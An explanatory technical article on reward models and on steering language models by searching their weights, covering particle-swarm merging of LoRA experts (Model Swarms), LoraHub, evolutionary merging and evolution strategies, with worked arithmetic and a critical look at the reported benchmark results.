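# Steering language models by searching their weights for high reward-model scores

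## Reward models, weights, and two places to search

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. A model trained only on text from the internet continues documents and often fails to answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this training uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers usually use these judgements to train a second network, called a reward model, to give better answers higher scores. They then use the scores to train the language model.

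A reward model's score can guide a search over a language model's answers or over its weights. In output-space optimisation, the language model writes several replies to a prompt, and their scores determine which reply the user sees or which replies further training makes more likely. Weight-space search tries different settings of the weights, measures how well each resulting model's answers score on average, and moves towards the settings that score well.

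### Training a reward model

The raw material is comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one; the annotator may be a paid worker, a specialist or another AI system. Developers then take a language model and add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They train this network so that preferred answers score above rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

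P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split between annotators. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that 73 per cent will choose A, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88 per cent. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. This loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher and close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the procedure amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

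A reward model's predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves those choices unchanged, so training does not determine where zero lies. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that an answer is 70 per cent good. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a reward model on comparisons not used in training, and on the behaviour of the language models it helps to produce, rather than reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

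Even a well-fitted score is only a proxy for what people want, partly because the labels behind it are imperfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that an annotator may reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. Lambert adds that people's preferences shift as they label a long series of examples, though training treats each label as independent of the last.

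*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions behind the formula and warns that real data often violate them. Preferences must be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. One number must capture everything that matters about an answer, and it must make no difference which annotator supplied a label. Suppose half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones. The best-fitting scores for a short and a long answer are then equal, just as they would be if nobody cared about length.

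Converting ratings into preference pairs discards some detail before the reward model is trained. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the example of UltraFeedback, a data set that rates answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. After conversion, two answers rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two answers rated 2 and 3. The paper also describes verbosity bias, a well-known problem in which the reward model gives longer answers higher scores whether or not the extra length helps.

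### Weights, experts and adapters

The weights of a seven-billion-weight model pick out a point in a space of seven billion dimensions, just as two coordinates pick out a point on a map. Changing any weight moves the point. Every point is a complete model with its own behaviour, but most of these models write gibberish, so a search needs a sensible place to start.

Fine-tuning supplies such places by continuing to train a base model on a narrower body of data, which moves the weights from one useful point to another. An expert is a base model fine-tuned for one kind of data, task or preference. Many models are publicly available. *Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 922,559 on the sharing site Hugging Face in September 2024. Experts fine-tuned from the same base model have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. We can therefore average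 two experts, or subtract one from another, weight by weight.

Many experts exist only as LoRA adapters. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. If W is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The 8 is the rank, which the developer chooses. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million in W. Adapters therefore take little storage and are easy to swap, and a search that changes only the adapter has far fewer numbers to adjust. However, it can reach only models within a small correction of the base.

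### Comparing answers

Suppose a user sends one prompt and the language model writes four answers, which the reward model scores at 0.40, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.70. Best-of-n sampling, with n = 4, returns the answer that scored 0.70 and discards the others. The weights do not change, as Lambert stresses, so the next prompt needs four new answers and four new scores. To make a lasting change, developers can fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, a method known as rejection sampling.

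Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses the scores to train the model. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO then adjusts the language model's weights to make the answer's tokens more probable if the score is above the estimate and less probable if it is below. The adjustment follows the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change in each weight would alter those probabilities. To limit the size of each update, PPO stops counting a token once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, relative to the model that wrote the answer.

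Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. For several answers to the same prompt, it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The four answers above have an average of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so their relative scores are −1.52, −0.16, +0.48 and +1.20. Unlike best-of-4, which keeps one answer, GRPO trains on all four, making the two with positive relative scores more likely and the other two less likely.

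Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, widening the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers.

### Comparing models

The name "weight-space search" can mislead, because PPO and GRPO also end with new weights. The approaches differ in what they vary and score. Output-space methods vary the answers a model writes. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) gives the examples of raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and rewording the prompt. A weight-space search varies the model itself, for example by adding random noise to the weights or blending the weights of existing experts, and then tests how well each new model performs.

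The idea is older than language models. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) traces it through earlier reinforcement learning, where researchers added noise to a system's parameters instead of its actions. On continuous control tasks, such as steering a simulated robot, noise that stayed the same through a whole attempt worked at least as well as noise added to each action. One plausible reason is that its effects are more consistent. In a language model, a change to the weights affects every token of every answer, while random sampling makes a fresh draw at each token. Those results come from much smaller networks, and the same paper notes that such methods have largely been absent from RLVR, a major branch of language-model training in which a program checks whether answers to problems in areas like mathematics are correct.

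To compare whole models, a search needs a rule that turns each one into a number. This is the utility function. When the scorer is a reward model, the usual choice is a plain average:

f(θ) = (1/N) × [r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(x_N, y_N)]

The symbol θ stands for one complete setting of the weights, x₁ to x_N are the prompts, and each y is model θ's answer to the matching prompt. Feng and colleagues used 200 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions. The prompts must stay the same throughout the search. Bradley–Terry training doesn't set a zero point for each prompt's scores, so some prompts may get high scores whatever the answer. If all models are scored on the same prompts, this offset shifts every average by the same amount and doesn't affect the comparison.

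Suppose three candidate models answer the same 200 prompts, with average reward-model scores of 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64. The search keeps the third model, which then answers each new prompt only once. Scoring the candidates took 600 answers. Best-of-4 writes three extra answers per prompt, so it would reach the same number after 200 user prompts. Real searches try many more than three candidates and so take more user prompts to break even, but their extra work still happens once at the start, while best-of-4 repeats its extra work for every prompt. The 0.64 is not comparable to the 0.70 from the earlier example, which is the best of four attempts at one prompt rather than an average over 200. On any particular prompt, the third model may well do worse than the other two candidates.

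The average also hides how scores vary across prompts. A model that scores 0.64 on every prompt has the same utility as one that scores 0.94 on half of them and 0.34 on the rest, even if the weak half consists of all the medical questions. The average doesn't show which answers, or which words in them, produced the score. GRPO with four answers to each of 200 prompts learns from 800 scores, each tied to a particular text, and uses a gradient to work out which way to change every weight. A search that evaluates one model on those prompts gets only one number, so it has to try other models to find out which way to change the weights.

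Chance adds to the difficulty. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages over 200 prompts will typically vary by about 0.015 by chance (somewhat less when the same prompts are hard for both models). The lead of 0.03 in the example is twice that, so it is probably real, but a search that makes hundreds of such comparisons will sometimes select weights that scored higher only by chance.

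The search needs no gradients. It only runs each model and scores its answers, which takes less memory than training because training must also store the intermediate results used to compute the gradient. The search also allows a wider choice of scorer. PPO and GRPO can use a reward model that outputs only a number, but they need a number for each answer. A utility function can be any rule that assigns a number to a whole model. Feng and colleagues used several: accuracy on a test, ratings from another language model on a scale of 1 to 10, and the harmonic mean of results on two tasks, which is low if either result is low. Such a harmonic mean has no natural division into rewards for single answers. Feng and colleagues also warn of misuse, since the same procedure can search just as easily for weights that score worst on a test of toxic language.

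### Terms for describing the result

Four terms recur in research on what such optimisation does to a model.

KL divergence measures how far a changed model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. It is the average, over text that the changed model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the changed model's probability to the original's. It is zero if the models are identical, and 0.37 if the original splits its probability evenly between two possible next words and the changed model splits it 90 to 10. PPO and GRPO commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from what they maximise, which penalises drift from the original model. The utility function f(θ) above has no such term. Distance in weight space is not a substitute, because a small move in one direction can change the output much more than a large move in another.

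A Pareto front describes conflicting preferences. If three models score (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.8) for brevity and detail, none beats another on both, so all three belong to the front. A model at (0.5, 0.5) does not, because the model at (0.6, 0.6) is better on both. Feng and colleagues use "Pareto-optimal" more loosely, for experts that do better after a search on two related tasks than after a search on one. Their finding concerns tasks that help each other and does not establish that no better trade-off exists.

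Controllability is how reliably, and over what range, a chosen objective or setting moves behaviour in the intended direction. An answer-length setting that works from one sentence to five pages gives more control than one that works only from two to three paragraphs. *Model Swarms* uses the word more narrowly, for the scores a search reaches on reward models with opposite preferences about length.

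Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score while what it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, and a search on 200 prompts can lead to both. A model that scores well on those prompts but poorly on new ones has overfitted. If it also scores well on new prompts, but readers find its answers no better than before, the problem is the score itself, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not reveal it.

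## Searching among blends of existing experts

A utility function ranks models, but a search also needs a way to choose which model to try next. Model Swarms, by Feng and colleagues, chooses new candidates based on where earlier ones scored well or badly. It adapts particle swarm optimisation, which Kennedy and Eberhart introduced in 1995, inspired by flocks of birds and schools of fish. In that method, candidate solutions called particles move through a space, each steering towards the best positions that it and the others have visited. In Model Swarms, each particle is an expert. Its position is the expert's weights, and its velocity is the direction and distance those weights move at each step.

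### Setting up the swarm

Feng and colleagues started from Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, and trained one LoRA adapter on each of ten parts of Tulu-v2, a public collection of instruction data. The parts include step-by-step reasoning, code, scientific literature and chat conversations. The remaining steps use only arithmetic on the ten adapters, with no further gradient training.

The search first enlarges the pool to 20. It picks two experts at random, draws a number t between 0 and 1, and makes a new particle by interpolation:

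x_new = t × x_a + (1 − t) × x_b

With t = 0.7, each number in the new adapter is 0.7 times the matching number in expert a plus 0.3 times the one in expert b. Ten such draws give ten extra particles.

Each particle also needs a starting velocity. The search picks a random member of the swarm and sets the velocity to the difference between the two positions, so the particle starts out moving toward that member. Feng and colleagues warn against the simpler option of pointing every particle at the current best expert, because the whole swarm would converge on it before exploring much else.

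The utility function then scores all 20 particles. If the scorer is a reward model and the validation set has 200 prompts, this requires generating 4,000 answers. The search records the best position each particle has visited (its personal best) and the best and worst positions any particle has visited (the global best and global worst).

### One step of the search

In every iteration, each particle gets a new velocity and then takes a step:

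v_new = (1/C) × [r_v φ_v v + r_p φ_p (p − x) + r_g φ_g (g − x) − r_w φ_w (g_w − x)]

C = r_v φ_v + r_p φ_p + r_g φ_g + r_w φ_w

x_new = x + λ v_new

Here x is the particle's position and v its current velocity. The term r_v φ_v v is inertia, which keeps the particle moving in its current direction. The difference p − x points from the particle to its personal best, and g − x points to the global best. The last term has a minus sign, so it pushes the particle away from the global worst, g_w.

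The developer sets the four coefficients φ, which determine how strongly each influence counts. The search draws four new random factors r, each between 0 and 1, for every particle at each iteration. Dividing by C turns the coefficients into shares that add up to 1, so halving all four random factors would have no effect. The step length λ sets how far the particle travels along its new velocity.

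To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a particle has only two weights and is at x = (0, 0) with velocity v = (1, 0). Its personal best is p = (0, 1), the global best is g = (2, 1) and the global worst is g_w = (−1, 0). The coefficients are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and all random factors are 1, so C = 1.

| Influence | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0.2 × (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Personal best | 0.3 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) |
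| Global best | 0.4 × (2, 1) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Global worst | −0.1 × (−1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |

The contributions add up to a new velocity of (1.1, 0.7). With a step length of 0.5, the particle moves to (0.55, 0.35). Random factors of 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 would have given the global best a larger share and taken the particle to about (0.81, 0.37).

After the move, the utility function scores the new position, and the search updates its records. If a particle has not improved on its personal best for five iterations, the search returns it to that position with zero velocity. The step length shrinks by 5 per cent per iteration, so a starting value of 0.5 falls to 0.3 after ten iterations and 0.04 after fifty. The run ends after fifty iterations, or earlier if the global best has not changed for ten. The search returns the best position found during the run, so the result never scores lower on the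 validation prompts than the best starting expert.

### How far the particles can travel

An adapter for a seven-billion-weight model contains millions of numbers, but the formulas above imply that a search with ten experts explores at most nine dimensions. This is an inference from the algorithm, not a result that Feng and colleagues state.

With two experts, every interpolation between them lies on the straight line through both. The starting velocities are differences between points on that line, so they run along it. Each term in the velocity formula is a number multiplied by the old velocity or by a difference between two positions that particles have already visited. No step can therefore leave the line. By the same reasoning, three experts confine the search to a plane, and ten confine it to a space of nine dimensions or fewer. Every position can be written as

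x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀x₁₀, where a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀ = 1

Mathematicians call this set of positions the affine span of the experts. Nine of the coefficients determine the tenth. The ten extra particles are blends of the experts, so they add no dimensions. Restarts add none either, because they return a particle to an earlier position.

The coefficients can be negative or larger than 1. Inertia can carry a particle past an expert, and repulsion from the global worst can push it outside the region between the experts. The search can therefore exaggerate the differences between experts as well as average the experts.

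The argument depends on each random factor being a single number for the whole model. If the search drew a separate factor for every weight, particles could leave the span. The formula has one factor per influence, and Feng and colleagues note that the same arithmetic applies to all parameters. To help a stuck search, they suggest drawing the factors from the range −0.2 to 1, so that particles occasionally move backwards, though they would still stay within the span.

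Nine dimensions can still contain models that behave quite differently from the starting experts. Across four data sets, 44.8 per cent of the questions that every starting expert had got wrong were answered correctly by at least one model in the finished swarm. Some of these successes may be luck, since a question counts as solved if any one of many models gets it right. New information is harder to acquire. Feng and colleagues also used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, as the utility function, but the search could not reliably improve it. This is what one would expect if only nine numbers could change.

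LoRA adds a complication, because an adapter's correction is the product BA. Averaging the matrices of two adapters and then multiplying gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

whereas the average of the two weight changes is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The results can differ greatly. Shrink each matrix to a single number, and let B₁ = A₁ = 1 and B₂ = A₂ = −1. Both adapters then make the same change, +1, but averaging their factors gives 0 × 0, which is no change at all.

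Feng and colleagues measure peak storage in copies of the adapters. This suggests that their search blends the factors A and B rather than their product BA, since the sum of two products generally needs a larger adapter. If so, the positions form a flat nine-dimensional space of adapter numbers, while the weight changes they produce form a curved surface of at most nine dimensions. *PopuLoRA* (2026), which evolves a population of adapters between periods of ordinary training, uses some operations that act on BA and others that add noise to A and B directly.

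### What the ablations found

Feng and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time and tested each reduced version on four benchmarks. MMLU contains exam questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, NLGraph contains problems about networks of nodes, and AbstainQA tests whether a model declines to answer when its answer would be wrong.

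| Version | MMLU | HellaSwag | NLGraph | AbstainQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.583 | 0.652 | 0.672 | 0.175 |
| No expansion from 10 to 20 | 0.504 | 0.587 | 0.530 | 0.099 |
| Zero starting velocity | 0.516 | 0.615 | 0.523 | 0.049 |
| No repulsion from the worst | 0.534 | 0.631 | 0.534 | 0.025 |
| Constant step length | 0.517 | 0.611 | 0.536 | 0.095 |
| No restarts | 0.532 | 0.628 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
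| No randomness | 0.528 | 0.611 | 0.541 | 0.072 |

Every removal lowered all four scores. Feng and colleagues conclude that the expansion by interpolation, which they call crossover, helps most. That is true on MMLU and HellaSwag, but removing the starting velocities lowered the NLGraph score more, and removing repulsion lowered the AbstainQA score more. By the span argument, the expansion does not let the search reach any new models. It probably helps because the search tries twice as many positions per iteration with 20 particles as with ten.

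The last row shows the results without any of the three sources of randomness: the interpolation, the starting velocities and the factors r. Feng and colleagues report an average drop of 23.5 per cent. Much of this comes from AbstainQA, where the score was already close to zero and fell by 59 per cent. The average drop on the other three benchmarks is 12 per cent.

The ranking of the parts is less certain than the overall pattern. Removing only the expansion gives 0.504 on MMLU, but removing all three random elements gives 0.528. On a test of 1,000 questions, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. The full algorithm's scores also come from the best of many runs. Averaged over settings of the step length and the coefficients, it scored 0.557 on MMLU and 0.585 on NLGraph, much closer to the reduced versions' scores. If the reduced versions had fewer runs to choose from, that explains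 part of their drop.

A separate experiment compared four pools of ten experts: ten different experts, five experts in two copies each, two experts in five copies each, and one expert in ten copies. Scores generally rose with the number of different experts, and ten different experts beat ten copies of one by 35.3 per cent on average over five data sets. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity matters. However, there are no differences between ten copies of one expert, so no particle can move and the search returns the expert it started with. The 35.3 per cent therefore measures the gain from the whole procedure over one unsearched expert. The intermediate pools are more informative about diversity, since two experts allow movement along a line and five allow movement in up to four dimensions.

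The particle that finished best had started as the best in only 10.4 per cent of searches, and had started in the bottom half in 56.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues call such experts "diamonds in the rough". About half of the winners would come from the bottom half even if starting rank made no difference. The result fits the mechanism, since every particle moves towards the same global best and soon has similar weights. Searches without the top expert gave a stronger result, as the remaining nine together produced models that beat it by an average of 35.4 per cent on four data sets.

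### Runs and cost

Because the search is random, two runs from the same experts can end at different models. In a series of up to 200 runs, 73 per cent found an expert that beat the best of 12 baselines, including simple averaging and other ways of combining models. Several of these baselines were themselves the best of 200 attempts, which made them harder to beat. The success rate probably varies between tasks. On MMLU, the swarm's average of 0.557 is below the strongest baseline's 0.568.

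Feng and colleagues obtained their headline scores by running up to 200 to 1,000 searches per objective, with randomly chosen coefficients and step lengths, and reporting the expert with the highest utility. Choosing among so many runs also selects more strongly for whatever the utility function measures.

One run with 20 particles, 50 iterations and 200 prompts needs at most 204,000 answers, including the first round of scoring. Best-of-4 sampling generates three extra answers per user prompt, so it would reach that number after 68,000 prompts. For 200 full-length runs, the break-even point is 13.6 million prompts. Early stopping and skipping evaluations both reduce these figures. When Feng and colleagues skipped up to 80 per cent of the evaluations, performance fell by an average of 6.0 per cent.

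Running time grows in proportion to the number of particles and iterations. Adding processors reduces it only up to a point. On a cluster with 16 A100 GPUs, searches with ten experts ran fastest on five GPUs, because using more added more coordination time than it saved.

Memory is less of an obstacle. A search with n particles stores at most 3n + 1 adapters, or 61 for a swarm of 20. If each adapter is 0.4 per cent of the size of the base model, as in the earlier example of a rank-8 correction, all 61 together take up about a quarter as much space as the base model. Searching over full seven-billion-weight models instead would require storing 61 complete copies, or roughly 850 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

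### Searching over mixing coefficients

If every particle is a blend of ten experts, a search could also adjust the ten coefficients directly. *LoraHub* (2023) does this by assigning one coefficient to each adapter, combining the adapters number by number, and testing the blend on a few examples of a new task. It minimises the model's prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which discourages extreme blends. Because it has so few numbers to tune, the method uses gradient-free optimisers such as CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). CMA-ES draws a batch of candidate settings, scores them, and then shifts and reshapes the region it samples from so that the next batch is more likely to contain good settings.

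LoraHub's coefficients need not add up to 1, so with ten adapters it can search ten dimensions, one more than Model Swarms. The extra dimension lets it shrink the whole blend towards the base model. If Model Swarms does better with the same experts, the reason must be how or how long it searches, not the range of models it can reach.

Evolutionary merging searches a larger space. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) gives each layer its own settings for how much of each model to mix in and how many of the fine-tuned changes to discard. CMA-ES tunes these settings against a measure such as accuracy. Layers can therefore take different proportions from the same expert, which a Model Swarms particle cannot do. The version Feng and colleagues used as a baseline was narrower because it combined layers from only the top two experts.

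All these methods use most of their compute to test candidates. *Model Merging* (2026) describes repeated evaluation as a substantial computational burden of evolutionary approaches. Bayesian optimisation can reduce this burden by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and using it to choose the next candidate. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), this gives competitive merges with far fewer evaluations than evolutionary search, particularly when the only unknowns are continuous mixing coefficients. A ten-expert swarm search can be recast as a problem of this kind with nine unknowns.

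### Later methods and outside tests

Feng and colleagues reported that Model Swarms beat LoraHub by wide margins on reasoning tasks, for example 0.459 to 0.354 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The lead was much smaller when Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*. They trained ten experts from the smaller Gemma-2-2B and gave every adaptive method the same 200 examples. Averaged over five runs, Model Swarms beat the best single expert on all 12 data sets but beat LoraHub on only five. Across all 12, Model Swarms and LoraHub had nearly equal averages, at 40.6 and 40.2, and LoraHub was slightly ahead on GSM8K. A near tie makes sense if the two methods explore almost the same blends, but the results may also have been closer because Zhang, Ye and colleagues used a smaller model and averaged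 their runs instead of reporting the best of hundreds.

The same paper introduced GENOME, a genetic algorithm that interpolates between high-scoring models, adds small random changes to some of their weights, and keeps the better results. The random changes let it leave the experts' span. GENOME scored higher than Model Swarms on ten data sets, tied on one and lost on one. An extended version, GENOME+, scored 10.75 per cent higher on average, but it combines the answers of three models, so it takes more compute to run. Removing the random changes from GENOME+ lowered its scores by 4.7 per cent on average over three data sets, while choosing survivors at random lowered them by 14.7 per cent.

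A small search with GENOME, using ten models and ten iterations, took between 13 and 43 minutes on one A100, depending on the task.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how many experts a swarm can use in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*. Model Swarms scored 10.1 on the MATH benchmark with two adapters, 16.2 with four and 15.0 with ten. Scores on common-sense questions followed a similar pattern, but emotion recognition kept improving slightly up to ten adapters. The paper attributes the plateau to overlap between experts. Performance peaked when the number of experts was close to the number of independent directions that account for about 95 per cent of the variation among their weights. Nine dimensions may therefore overestimate the size of the useful space. By contrast, Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that adding particles kept improving Model Swarms as the population grew from 10 to 40.

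These two papers share several authors, so they count as one outside check. Both used task benchmarks and neither tested a reward model, so they support the benchmark results but not the results on general, verbose and concise reward models.

Other successors change the starting pool or the purpose of the search. *PSO-Merging* (Zhang, Zhang and Feng, 2025) ran a particle swarm on full models instead of adapters, without repulsion from the worst position. It added the base model to the swarm, along with a thinned copy of each expert, made by resetting a random 80 per cent of the fine-tuned changes to zero and multiplying the rest by five. With three experts, this gives seven particles, which can span six dimensions, while the experts alone span at most two. On Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the average score over three tasks rose from 59.5 with the three original experts to 61.1 with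 all seven particles. The larger swarm also evaluated more than twice as many models, so the extra dimensions may not account for the whole gain.

*PSO-Merging* reports a much larger lead over a CMA-ES search for mixing weights, which averaged 52.0 on the same tasks. But the searches were very short. By the paper's formula, CMA-ES got a little over 15 evaluations, too few to provide much information about where good settings lie, while seven particles taking five steps use 35. The experiment supports using particle swarms for quick searches, but doesn't show which method is better with more evaluations. *Heterogeneous Swarms* (2025) reuses Feng and colleagues' ten experts to build systems of several models, searching over each model's role and weights.

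Feng and colleagues found that searching among existing experts beat training a new one. Fine-tuning on the 200 validation examples gave 0.279 on GSM8K, compared with 0.459 for the search. But the fine-tuned model scored only 0.450 on MMLU, worse than the best unmodified expert at 0.537, which suggests that it had overfitted and was a weak baseline.

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, reached a less favourable conclusion about related methods, including LoraHub. They collected 958 adapters that users had published for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tested them on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples per task. Merging improved on the base model but gave little benefit over a new adapter trained on the same examples. When the pool included that new adapter, the choice of published adapters hardly mattered, and adapters filled with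 random numbers did about as well.

Liu and colleagues suggest that blending helped mainly by limiting overfitting, and that little knowledge passed from the old adapters to the new task. They did find such transfer when they built a pool of adapters closely related to the tasks. Their experiments did not include Model Swarms. A new adapter of this kind also needs labelled answers, which a reward-model objective does not supply.

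## Searching by random changes to the weights

GENOME adds small random changes to its blends of experts, which lets it reach weights outside the experts' span. Evolution strategies (ES) use only random changes. They start from a single model, make many copies with different noise added to the weights, score each copy with the utility function, and move the original weights towards the copies that scored high.

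Rechenberg and Schwefel developed evolution strategies (ES) in the 1970s, and Salimans and colleagues applied them to deep networks in 2017. Most later work used networks with at most a few million weights, and often tried 10,000 or more altered networks per step. Language models have about a thousand times as many weights, and a theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues (2019) found that the difficulty of searching over weights rises with the square of their number. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless used ES to adjust every weight of models with up to eight billion weights, and tried only 30 altered models per step.

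### One step of an evolution strategy

At each step, the search starts from the current weights θ and draws N noise vectors, ε₁ to ε_N. Each vector holds one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying a vector ε_n by a small noise scale σ and adding the result to θ gives an altered model with weights θ + σε_n.

Each altered model answers the training prompts and receives a score R_n. Qiu and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token. The same weights then always produce the same answers, so no model can score higher through lucky sampling.

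The search converts the scores into z-scores, as GRPO does for answers to a single prompt, and then moves the weights:

Z_n = (R_n − mean) / standard deviation

θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × [Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N]

The learning rate α sets the length of the step, which moves the weights toward noise that led to above-average scores and away from noise that led to below-average ones. In their main experiments, Qiu and colleagues set N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, and repeated the step 500 times.

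Suppose a model has two weights, θ = (1, 2), and the search draws only two noise vectors, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

| | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ε | (1, −2) | (−1, 1) |
| Altered weights | (1.1, 1.8) | (0.9, 2.1) |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| z-score | +1 | −1 |
| z-score × noise | (1, −2) | (1, −1) |

The last row averages to (1, −1.5). Multiplying by 0.05 gives a step of (0.05, −0.075), so the new weights are (1.05, 1.925). The first weight rises because the model with the higher first weight did better, and the second falls because the model with the lower second weight did better.

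Two different scores always give z-scores of +1 and −1, so scores of 0.501 and 0.499 would have produced the same step. With 30 vectors, the z-scores reflect which gaps are larger, but they are still scaled to a standard deviation of 1, however small the differences between the raw scores. If the scores differ only by chance, the weights keep moving in a random direction. One advantage of z-scores is that a reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect them.

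The z-scores sum to zero, so each step lies within the 29 dimensions spanned by the differences between the 30 noise vectors. The next step uses fresh noise, so it can move in new directions. ES is therefore not confined to a fixed set of dimensions, as a ten-expert swarm is to nine, but it searches in random directions instead of ones that come from earlier training.

Storing the noise for a model with seven billion weights would take 14 gigabytes per noise vector at two bytes per number, or 420 gigabytes for 30 vectors. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seeds, the short numbers that start a random number generator, because the same seed always produces the same noise. The program adds noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the model, then regenerates the noise from its seed and subtracts it. The final update regenerates each vector once more. Apart from the model, this needs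 extra memory for only one layer. Several processors can test different seeds at once and exchange little more than seeds and scores.

### Does noise smooth the reward?

A small change to the weights can alter one token early in an answer and turn a correct solution into a wrong one. The score may therefore jump up and down as the weights change, which gives a search little guidance.

Averaging the score over noise smooths out such jumps. For example, a model with a single weight w might answer correctly only when w is above 0. At w = −0.001, the model and its immediate neighbours all score 0, so the slope doesn't show which way to move w. But if the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.001, about 16 per cent of the altered copies land above 0 and answer correctly. At w = −0.0005, 31 per cent do. The average score therefore rises gradually as w approaches 0, even though the original score stays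 at 0. Without z-scoring, the ES update points on average along the gradient of this smoothed score.

That property follows from the mathematics. Qiu and colleagues also hypothesize that it explains why ES did better than reinforcement learning in their experiments. Reinforcement learning also averages over randomness, but it draws new random values at every token. They argue that this makes the estimated gradient very noisy for long answers and does not necessarily smooth the score as a function of the weights. They acknowledge that the hypothesis still lacks direct evidence.

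*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why so few noise vectors suffice. It finds that a small number of directions account for most of the change in reward. Many random vectors will therefore move the weights partly along a useful direction, and a search can combine these vectors without exploring billions of directions separately. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that ES must beat a well-tuned gradient method.

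### The disputed Countdown results

Qiu and colleagues tested ES mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, it can use 100, 50, 6 and 3 to make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A program checks the result. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO with 30 answers per prompt and 17.9 for PPO. ES used the same settings for every model, while the other methods used the best of four settings for each model.

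Two later papers found a smaller advantage for ES or none. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO on two models and four tasks. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, usually by 3 or 4 points. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and found ES ahead on three of four tasks after 100 iterations and on all four after 300.

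The Countdown scores are easiest to compare by model (all figures are percentages of puzzles solved):

| Model | Experiment | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qiu and colleagues | 38.8 | 51.6 |
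| Llama-3.2-3B | Hoy and colleagues, 100 iterations | 37.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues, 100 iterations | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues, 300 iterations | 74.5 | 78.6 |

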